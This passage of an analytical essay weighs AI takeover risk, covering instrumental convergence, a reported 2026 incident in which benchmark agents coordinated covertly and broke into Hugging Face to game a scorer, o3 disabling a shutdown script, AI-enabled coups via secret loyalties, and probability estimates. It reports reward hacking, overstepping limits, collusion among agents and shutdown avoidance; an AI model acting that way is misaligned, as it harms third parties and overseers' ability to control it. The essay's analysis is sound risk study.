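The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a robot needs no such drive to resist people. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 2% chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way. Disabling the switch raises its expected score from 0.98 to 1, so the robot disables it. If its designers subtract 0.1 points for touching the switch, disabling it would score only 0.9, so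 the robot leaves it alone.

LeCun replied that designers would of course include such safeguards. He and Russell therefore agree about what the robot would do in each case. They disagree about whether designers can anticipate every way a very capable system might interfere with people, and whether training would reliably instill the safeguards.

### Whether training installs the intended goals

Thorstad collects several examples of training that went wrong in simple systems. Developers rewarded the wrong thing when they trained one agent to reduce the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent was correctly rewarded for opening chests with keys, but it learned a goal that matched the reward only in the training environment. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

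Thorstad doubts that such errors would grow into catastrophe, because modern systems understand what people mean. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an old model, it rejected the plan and gave sensible moral reasons.

His test is good evidence that language models understand the instruction better than the tomato agent would have. But discussing a hypothetical plan with a model is a poor test of what it does under pressure to complete a task when a forbidden method would help. The events of July 2026 are a much better test.

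### The attack on Hugging Face

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. The instructions ruled out other methods. But the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents an impossible task.

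The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual filters against hacking. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research wrote after six days at OpenAI.

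The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had found a shortcut to the secret strings, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained that way. They thought data at Hugging Face might help them work out how to fool the scorer. METR believes that OpenAI had no such check in place, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the strings.

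METR had AI analysts tag the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent.

| Apparent motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
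| Doing a job that another agent had assigned or that fell to them in a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting their test software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These numbers are rough. METR did not have time to check the tags in detail. For its analysis it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies but isn't confident that it would have caught one. The motives also come from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that drove their behaviour.

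Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this manipulation. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one.

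This weakens Thorstad's reply about moral understanding, because these agents understood the rules and broke them anyway. It does not refute his point about degree, because breaking into a company for a test score is very far from disempowering humanity.

The agents' behaviour supports some parts of instrumental convergence better than others. Two thirds of the sampled agents were interested in infrastructure or login details useful for many purposes, which fits the idea that different tasks lead to the same resources. They cared much less about their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. One with a large budget left concluded, "Sacrifice rational." By contrast, in experiments by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of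 maths problems. A plausible explanation for both is that these systems value continued operation only when it helps with the goal, as Omohundro's argument should predict. It would also mean that a group of copies with a shared goal could be hard to deter by threatening any one of them.

The attack had mostly stopped before Hugging Face blocked it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 of the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Some agents noticed that their access no longer worked and either waited or told the others. OpenAI has reported that agents got further into its own systems over the following days, but METR did not investigate this.

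### Two readings of the attack

Christiano, who likens the attack to the start of a takeover attempt, blames the training methods. He thinks they produce models that pursue high scores and will cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead. These agents did not aim to take over, but on this view a more capable system could develop that aim from the same motive, because people who can lower its score, or switch it off before it gets one, are obstacles to a high score.

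An essay in the Breakthrough Journal finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own accord. They used tactics they had learned in training, many of which human hackers have used for decades. Training had also rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets in a poorly secured environment, with its usual safeguards off. The essay compares such tests to test flights that push a prototype aircraft until something breaks, and warns against treating the results as a forecast of catastrophe.

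Although the two accounts reach different conclusions, both say that training rewarded cheating and that the agents applied what they had learned in a new setting. The harm to a company whose servers the agents have broken into is much the same whether or not this counts as volition. The essay is more persuasive about the unusual conditions, because METR also found that the impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. But the comparison with test flights is too favourable to OpenAI, because Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of the test.

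The main question is whether stronger agents trained in similar ways would go further. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. The investigator may be right, but the investigation can't settle the question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks a full inquiry should answer, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and which training runs caused the behaviour. Both were outside the scope of METR's own report.

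Other incidents in 2026 suggest that the problem extends beyond one model. Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests, one Claude agent invented a person to vouch for its code, and another OpenAI research model reached the internet without permission. OpenAI researchers also told METR that agents there had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. These cases are good evidence that agents from more than one developer will break rules to complete a task. None is known to involve an agent that had a lasting goal of its own or was willing to kill or subjugate people.

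### Obedient systems and human coups

Even if all of this were solved, a perfectly obedient AI system could help a few people seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to take over a country today needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners controlled the army and the secret police, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

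AI could remove this obstacle. If a coup needs 20 commanders and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is only about 12%. Twenty copies of one AI system would probably all make the same decision, so if one copy has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey is also close to 90%.

Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways in which this could happen:

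- A head of state could openly insist on military and government systems that are loyal to him personally.
- Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. If those systems then helped to build their successors, they could pass it on.
- A small group could have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan strategy, hack opponents or design weapons.

The evidence about motives is much stronger for people than for AI systems. Some people clearly want absolute power and are willing to kill for it, but they lack the means. Armed forces still consist mostly of people, and the leading AI companies are usually only months apart. A coup becomes more plausible if states automate their armies, or if one company gets far ahead while AI replaces the employees who might have objected.

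Preventing people from using AI to stage a coup can conflict with preventing AI from taking over. A system that refuses to help with a coup has to judge for itself which orders are illegitimate, but acting on its own judgement against its owner's is what people fear in a takeover. The Breakthrough Journal essay calls misalignment an incoherent idea because people apply the word both to a model that follows an order to make a bioweapon and to one that ignores instructions and hacks a website. These are two different failures, and the first harms people other than the user, but the essay's examples do reflect a real conflict. The conflict is much milder if the system may refuse an order but may not do anything further to stop the person who gave it.

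### Whether anyone could hold on to the power

Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it to its owner, although companies and governments talk about it as something the owner would use. He compares the person in charge to a chief executive whose staff live and work much faster than he does. If they worked 50 times as fast, they would do 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks, in one eight-hour night. By morning he would have thousands of decisions to review and no time to understand them. The executive could approve whatever the staff recommended or hold everything up while rivals moved ahead.

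People could lose control of a system even if it weren't hostile. Control means being able to understand what a system is doing, overrule it, change its goals and shut it down, and each of these gets harder as the system becomes faster and more complex. The owner might keep the formal right to give orders long after losing the ability to judge whether the system was carrying them out.

If a superintelligence were truly loyal, its owner could get what he wanted without following the details. People often benefit from experts they can't supervise. A patient under anaesthetic has no control over the surgeon but usually wakes up better off. However, the patient can rely on the surgeon's training, colleagues and fear of a lawsuit, and on thousands of earlier patients who survived. The first owner of a superintelligence would have nothing comparable. His power would depend on a loyalty he couldn't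 check, which makes reliable training even more important than it is for weaker systems.

Aguirre's argument is therefore a strong reply to anyone who expects to win a race to superintelligence and then rule with it, but it is less reassuring about coups. A system could be good enough to replace soldiers and officials while being slow and simple enough for its owner to direct. A dictator could use such a system to seize a country years before anyone built one he could not control.

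### Which motives each outcome needs

| Outcome | What the AI system has to want | What people have to want |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a deliberate seizure | A goal that gives it reason to override people, with too little concern for them to stop it | Nothing in particular |
| An attack like the one on Hugging Face | Success at its task | Nothing in particular |
| A coup with obedient AI | Nothing beyond following orders | Power |
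| A terrorist attack with AI help | Nothing beyond following orders | To cause harm |
| A gradual handover | Nothing beyond doing its job | Cheaper or better work |
| An accident in a hospital or power grid | Nothing beyond doing its job | Nothing in particular |

To attempt a deliberate takeover, a system would need a goal that extends beyond its present task, or a task so open-ended that it is never finished. It would not need consciousness, hatred or a love of power. An agent that seeks a high score might stop once it had one, but if it wanted to keep that score permanently, it would have a reason to control anyone who could change it. The goal would also have to last from one day to the next, or be shared by many copies, because one short-lived agent could not finish such a long project.

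People could give an AI system a goal like this themselves. If a dictator ordered it to keep him in power indefinitely, its task would never end and would include controlling the population. If he later wanted to step down, the system might treat him as a threat to his rule too.

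## How likely it is, and what the estimates are worth

People who ask how likely an AI disaster is may mean the chance that superintelligence arrives by some date, the chance of a takeover if it arrives, or the chance of a takeover overall. A simple formula connects them:

P(takeover) = P(arrival) × P(takeover if it arrives) + P(no arrival) × P(takeover without it)

Suppose one person gives superintelligence a 90% chance of arriving by 2050 and thinks a takeover would then be 11% likely. Another gives it a 20% chance of arriving but thinks a takeover would then be 50% likely. If neither sees any other route to a takeover, both put the overall risk at about 10%. Although their totals match, they disagree about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be, so the second person would be far more frightened than the first if it arrived tomorrow.

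### Arrival dates and their definitions

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

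AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can accomplish every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2098, 56 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence. The two dates are inconsistent if taken literally, because an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation too. The difference in wording moves the date by 56 years, compared with a shift of 19 years over eight years of AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the gap between the two dates was even wider in 2023, at about 69 years.

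Some forecasts use an easier milestone. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which leaves out plumbing and surgery. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Separately, he gives even odds that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that. He considers the speed at which AI can improve itself one of the biggest unknowns. He thinks the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, has done some of the best modelling of this, but says even its members have little confidence in the results.

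The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. One of its scenarios for 2030 is "rapid" progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose that scenario as the closest description of 2030. The institute first reported this figure as the probability of the scenario and corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a discussion under *introducing leap the longitudinal expert ai panel*. The correction matters because experts can disagree even about what has already happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which 22% thought AGI already existed and 6% thought superintelligence did.

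Definitions explain part of the spread in these dates. Alexander's 2034, for most office jobs, naturally comes before the survey's 2042, for every task. But definitions can't explain Christiano's forecast. According to Mowshowitz, in November 2026 Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Superintelligence is the hardest of these milestones, yet his date for it is the earliest, so he disagrees with the others about the pace of progress. Most of the difference probably comes from the intelligence explosion he thinks likely. Some of it comes from timing, since the researchers answered the AI Impacts survey almost two years earlier.

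### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to calculate the risk, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), divides it into steps. It considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. They need not be superintelligent. The paper estimates the probability of each step by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

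| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
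| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on building agents, so the incentives are hard to doubt. Whether the systems themselves exist is more debatable, because current models do research-level mathematics but have poor judgement. Someone who regards both steps as certain would multiply only the remaining probabilities, 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, and get about 10%. Carlsmith himself had raised his estimate to over 10% by May 2022.

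He also explained why he expected at least one step in the chain to fail. He gave a 35% chance that the damage would stay below $1 trillion, partly because smaller accidents would come first and people would respond to them. And he thought that even $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would fall far short of the loss of all human power.

One objection to the calculation is that the steps depend on each other. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but Carlsmith admits that people may find this hard to imagine fully. Ignoring the dependence can cause a large error. For example, suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 10% chance if it is easy and an 80% chance if it is hard. Each step then has a 45% chance overall, and multiplying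 45% three times gives 9%. The correct answer is about 26%, because once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control and the next steps are more likely.

The number of steps can also distort the result. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so a longer list tends to give a lower final probability. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and twenty give 12%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith tested for it by reducing his argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. As he says, this is only mildly reassuring, because he already had his earlier answer in mind. A shorter list can make the estimate too high, because it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

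A third problem is that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps didn't. In a gradual handover, for example, people might lose power without any AI system ever causing a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith therefore treats his result as a lower bound and would add one or two percentage points for other routes that involve power-seeking AI. The addition could be larger. Three other independent routes with a 3% chance each would raise the total from 5% to about 13%.

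The result is also much less precise than it looks. Raising each of Carlsmith's probabilities by ten points (and the last to 100%) gives about 13%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence whether a step like these has a 40% or a 50% chance. When Carlsmith used his own low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The calculation is most useful for finding out where two people disagree. For example, a sceptic might accept every step except the one from $1 trillion of damage to total loss of power, and would then have to defend that specific objection.

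### What people have said the risk is

Most other published figures come without a calculation. Christiano gave his first set in September 2026, in his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*, and revised them on Patel's podcast in November. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, posted his on X, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, gave theirs in interviews with Palisade Research, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in May and June and published the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

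| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| Christiano, September | The same | Three years | 15% |
| Christiano, November | Loss of control | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Nanda | Human extinction | Not stated | At least 10% |
| Irving | Human extinction | Not stated | About 50% |
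| AI Impacts survey | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No limit | Median 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, if AI progress is rapid | AI causes the deaths of over a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Median 10% |
| The same experts, if AI progress is slow | The same | By 2100 | Median 2% |

Many of these people say 10%, but their estimates cover very different periods and outcomes. If the risk is spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while Christiano's 15% over three years is more than 5% a year. The institute's experts estimated the risk up to the end of the century, and their definition of a catastrophe could include an event that nine tenths of humanity survived.

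News reports often omit the conditions attached to these estimates. Christiano spoke of a risk well above 10% within a year, but only if developers go ahead at full speed, without precautions that would slow them down much. His "coin flip" applies to building AI in the fastest and easiest way possible, which he doesn't expect. His full-speed figures are a takeover risk above 10% and a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within the year. If a takeover in that year would need superintelligence, these figures imply at least a 30% chance of takeover once it arrives.

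His one-year figure more than doubled in two months. He told Patel that he had changed his mind about the pace because of AI's results in mathematics and computer science and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Infobae reports that his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration rose from 50% to about two thirds over the same period, on evidence he called low-confidence. His risk estimate therefore seems to have risen mostly because he thinks superintelligence is more likely to arrive soon, not because he has new reasons to think it would turn on people.

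According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Hinton said a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, which is weaker than making that estimate himself. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a much higher figure, 70% within three years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) traces that figure to a news site and notes that it assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

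Some well-known estimates are also quite old. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as saying in 2023 that there was a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". It also quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation. Neither phrase necessarily means extinction or takeover.

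Superforecasters have generally been less worried about extinction than AI specialists. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament put the chance of AI extinction this century near 3%. That was the specialists' median, and the superforecasters' was well below 1%. But superforecasters consider smaller disasters likely. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

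Risk estimates depend as much on the threshold for a "catastrophe" as forecasts of AGI's arrival do on the definition of AGI. IDM also describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The study's definition of catastrophic harm included $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to privacy. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave only a 1% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, even with rapid progress.

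Marcus, a sceptic, sees no credible way for AI to cause extinction in the near term, although he thinks it could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. Many researchers are closer to his view than the medians suggest. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 1% or less, while another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so outsiders have no consensus to defer to.

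### Who gets counted

These figures depend heavily on who gives them. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the typical audience member put the chance of extinction or severe loss of power at around 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. The wording differed slightly, AI had advanced in between, and people who attend such events are more likely to be worried already.

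Palisade admits that its interviews have the same problem. It found people through its own contacts, safety researchers were overrepresented, and most of those who agreed to talk had something they wanted to say. The interviewees' estimates show that some well-informed insiders are very alarmed, but not how common that alarm is inside the companies.

The AI Impacts survey is better because it invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at leading venues, whatever their views, but only about 10% replied. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The survey may therefore miss the people who know most about the newest models. The interviews include them but favor people who are concerned.

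Selection effects don't fully explain the estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports an earlier survey of people who worked on AI safety and governance, who might be expected to give the highest numbers. Their median was about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. AI researchers in general have since given the same median answer to a somewhat different question.

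### Probabilities without a reference class

An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from the records of thousands of similar houses, a group statisticians call a reference class. No comparable group of cases exists for superintelligence. Christiano told his Toronto audience that he has neither a reference class nor a quantitative model, and that any number is someone's subjective opinion. In September he had described his figures as a way to communicate roughly how big he thinks the problem is.

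The Breakthrough Journal essay is sceptical of quoting a personal "p(doom)", or probability of doom. Drawing on its writers' years of criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment, it argues that people should examine the routes to disaster, along with the assumptions and mathematics behind claims that only seem precise. It also argues that the focus on extinction distracts from more plausible catastrophes, such as a nuclear war, which would be unthinkably bad even if it left survivors.

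The critics are right that we learn very little from a bare number. When Irving compares the risk to a coin toss, nobody can check which assumptions his estimate depends on. The criticism applies less to Carlsmith, who sets out each step so that others can challenge it. Numbers are also more precise than words. Christiano says the risk of takeover within three years is "high", which without his September figures could reasonably be taken to mean anything from 5% to 90%.

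A more serious problem is that almost nothing can prove such estimates wrong in time. After a takeover, nobody would be checking forecasts, and each year without one is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If one forecaster puts the risk at 10% a year and another at 0.1%, a year without a takeover is 90% likely on the first estimate and 99.9% likely on the second. After ten such years, the first estimate would still be about a third as plausible, relative to the second, as it was at the start.

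The better test is to ask the same people about nearer and smaller events and later measure how accurate they were, as the Forecasting Research Institute does. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* summarises an article in which Bloomberg calls the institute's surveys the best attempt it knows of. The article's answer to whether AI will kill us all is that nobody knows, and its second-best answer is that AI probably won't, but the odds that it will are worryingly high.

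### How past forecasts have turned out

Most early forecasts of AI expected progress to be much faster than it was. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Sceptics cited failed predictions like this one for decades, with good reason.

In recent years, forecasters have mostly erred the other way, by underestimating the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another of the Clay Institute's problems would be solved by the end of 2026, and Greenblatt's forecast of AI's effect on research was far below METR's estimate. Christiano says his most obvious mistake has been to underestimate the pace. In Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, recorded in 2023, he gave very powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. The repeated changes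 to the AI Impacts date suggest that researchers as a group made the same mistake, although they don't prove that the new date is right.

This is a reason to take early arrival dates more seriously than most people did five years ago, but a much weaker reason to trust the same forecasters about takeover. Forecasters can predict that a model will soon prove harder theorems mostly by extending a trend, but to predict a takeover they have to judge motives, security and how governments would react. Someone who is excellent at extending trends could be no better than a well-informed amateur at making those judgements.

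### What forecasters have to gain

Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Talk of enormous danger also suggests that a company's product is enormously powerful, which could help the company attract investors. According to Infobae, Gizmodo made a similar point about safety organisations, some of which raise funds and benefit from a sense of urgency, but thought it would be cynical to consider only that.

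People also have incentives to play down the risk. A company that calls its product a threat to humanity invites regulation and lawsuits, and its staff may own shares that would fall in value. Commentators who built a reputation on doubting AI have reasons not to change their minds. Nanda says he would leave his job if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. He is probably sincere, but this also means he has to believe his work reduces the risk in order to stay.

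A forecaster's motives are a good reason to give less weight to an estimate that rests only on their authority. Motives matter much less when the forecaster has published an argument, because other people can check it. Statements against the speaker's own interest are also more informative, so a safety group that reported a fall in the risk would deserve extra attention, as would a company that reported dangerous behaviour by its own models.

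### What should change an estimate

Evidence should raise an estimate of the chance of takeover only if it is more likely in a world heading for takeover than in one that isn't. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. An observation three times as likely in a world heading for takeover changes the odds to 3 to 9, which is 25%. One that is only 1.2 times as likely raises the estimate to about 12%.

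The Hugging Face attack is probably fairly weak evidence about takeover itself, because we would expect current training to produce agents that cheat to get a score whether or not stronger systems would go on to seize power. It is stronger evidence about how well companies contain their agents. Ten alarming articles about the attack count as one piece of evidence, since they all describe the same event.

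Other observations would be more informative, and many of them affect only one part of the formula.

| Observation | Chance of early arrival | Chance of takeover if it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Models become as good as experts at choosing research directions | Up a lot | Little change |
| Progress slows at several companies although spending keeps growing | Down | Slightly down, since people get more time |
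| Agents in ordinary commercial use take access they were refused and hide it | Little change | Up |
| Agents pursue the same unauthorised goal across many unrelated tasks | Little change | Up a lot |
| Outside testers confirm that a training method stops cheating, and it keeps working in more capable models | Little change, or slightly up if developers pause less | Down a lot |
| Agents regularly report other agents' misbehaviour to people | Little change | Down |
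| Someone steals a leading model | Up if the thief can train a successor | Up |

Serious but limited accidents are harder to interpret. An accident reveals a danger that people may have underestimated, which should raise the estimate, but if companies and governments respond well, the risk may then fall below its earlier level. Carlsmith's calculation relied on this kind of response, so what people do in the year after an accident may be better evidence than the accident itself.

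## Whether the danger justifies control and regulation

People insure their houses against fire although most houses never burn down. The usual argument for restricting AI development is similar, because it needs only a small chance of an irreversible loss. It has four premises:

1. If development continues as it is, there is a real chance that people die out or permanently lose control.
2. Nobody could reverse that loss.
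3. Restrictions would make it noticeably less likely.
4. The restrictions would cost less than the reduction in risk is worth.

Even a probability of a few per cent would satisfy the first premise, and many published estimates are higher. Some people reject the premise because they can't picture a superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) replies that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were once just as hard to imagine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

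Governments have reason to err on the side of caution, because they can repeal a law that restricts AI too much but may not get another chance if they restrict it too little. This argument is weaker than it looks, though, because repealing the law wouldn't help anyone who had already died waiting for a cure it delayed.

The third premise is probably the most doubtful. A rule that developers evade, or that moves the work to a less careful country, imposes the burdens of restriction without reducing the danger.

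### A break-even case

A rough calculation that counts only the 8 billion or so people alive today can test the fourth premise. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points (from 5% to 4.9%, for example) would save about 8 million lives in expectation.

Delaying AI could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might help doctors prevent many of those deaths. If a rule delays AI by a year, the treatments it leads to also arrive a year later, and the number of additional deaths equals the number those treatments would eventually prevent each year.

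| Share of deaths that AI-aided medicine would eventually prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.0075 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.375 points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.75 points |

Cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore justifies a year's delay only if AI would prevent less than about 13% of deaths. If AI would end death altogether, someone who puts the extinction risk at 10% could justify the delay only if it removed at least about a thirteenth of that risk. For someone who puts the risk at 0.5%, even removing all of it would not justify the delay by this calculation.

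The calculation counts all deaths equally, although most people who die in a given year are old and would lose fewer years than the average victim of extinction. If medicine gave them only a little more time, delay would do less harm than the table suggests. The calculation also leaves out AI's other benefits, which would weaken the case for delay, and takeovers that leave people alive, which would strengthen it.

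Many rules would hardly delay AI. A security requirement that held it back by a week would lead to at most about 1.2 million deaths by this measure, so it would only have to cut the risk by about 0.014 percentage points to be justified. Precautions that cause so little delay are therefore easy to justify, while a ban lasting decades needs much stronger evidence that it would work.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

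Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs delay in a similar way but favors much less of it. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette as others have, because without superintelligence everyone alive today will eventually die.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a chance *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy if

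(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold is so high almost entirely because the calculation assumes that superintelligence would let people live very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the question of how long to wait is more useful. If lives after a successful launch would be very long, it is worth waiting another year as long as

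fall in catastrophe risk over the year > yearly death rate × chance that a launch now would go well

Suppose the risk is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year then cuts the risk by 2 points. But about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and those people miss the 80% chance of a good outcome, a loss of 0.75% × 80%, or 0.6 points. On these assumptions, the best wait is about ten years, by which time the risk has fallen to 7%. The best wait is somewhat shorter if we account for today's population ageing and dying at a higher rate.

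Bostrom's model supports a shorter wait because it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. At that rate, the first year of waiting in this example would lose 2 points and gain 2, so there would be no reason to wait. The rate is a reasonable average over people's remaining lives, but using it more than triples the loss from a short delay.

Under his own assumptions, Bostrom usually finds that the best delay is less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many versions of the model, he recommends moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest during that pause, because researchers could test the real system. But Christiano warns that someone could steal the finished model during the pause, so the plan needs much better security than companies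 have today. It also needs a lead over competitors long enough to cover the pause.

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, but he does not derive a policy from his models. A pause could come too early and discredit later calls to stop, or it could push the work into secret military programmes. AI might also advance abruptly after the pause if chips and algorithms had kept improving during it.

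### Whose interests count

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's claims are more limited, and he adds in the online version that he has left out other important factors, including an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk.

Including future generations could reverse the result. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, a one-year delay loses about a millionth of its future, so a cut in extinction risk of 0.0001 percentage points would justify it. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. Whether people who don't yet exist should count this much is a moral question that modelling AI progress can't settle.

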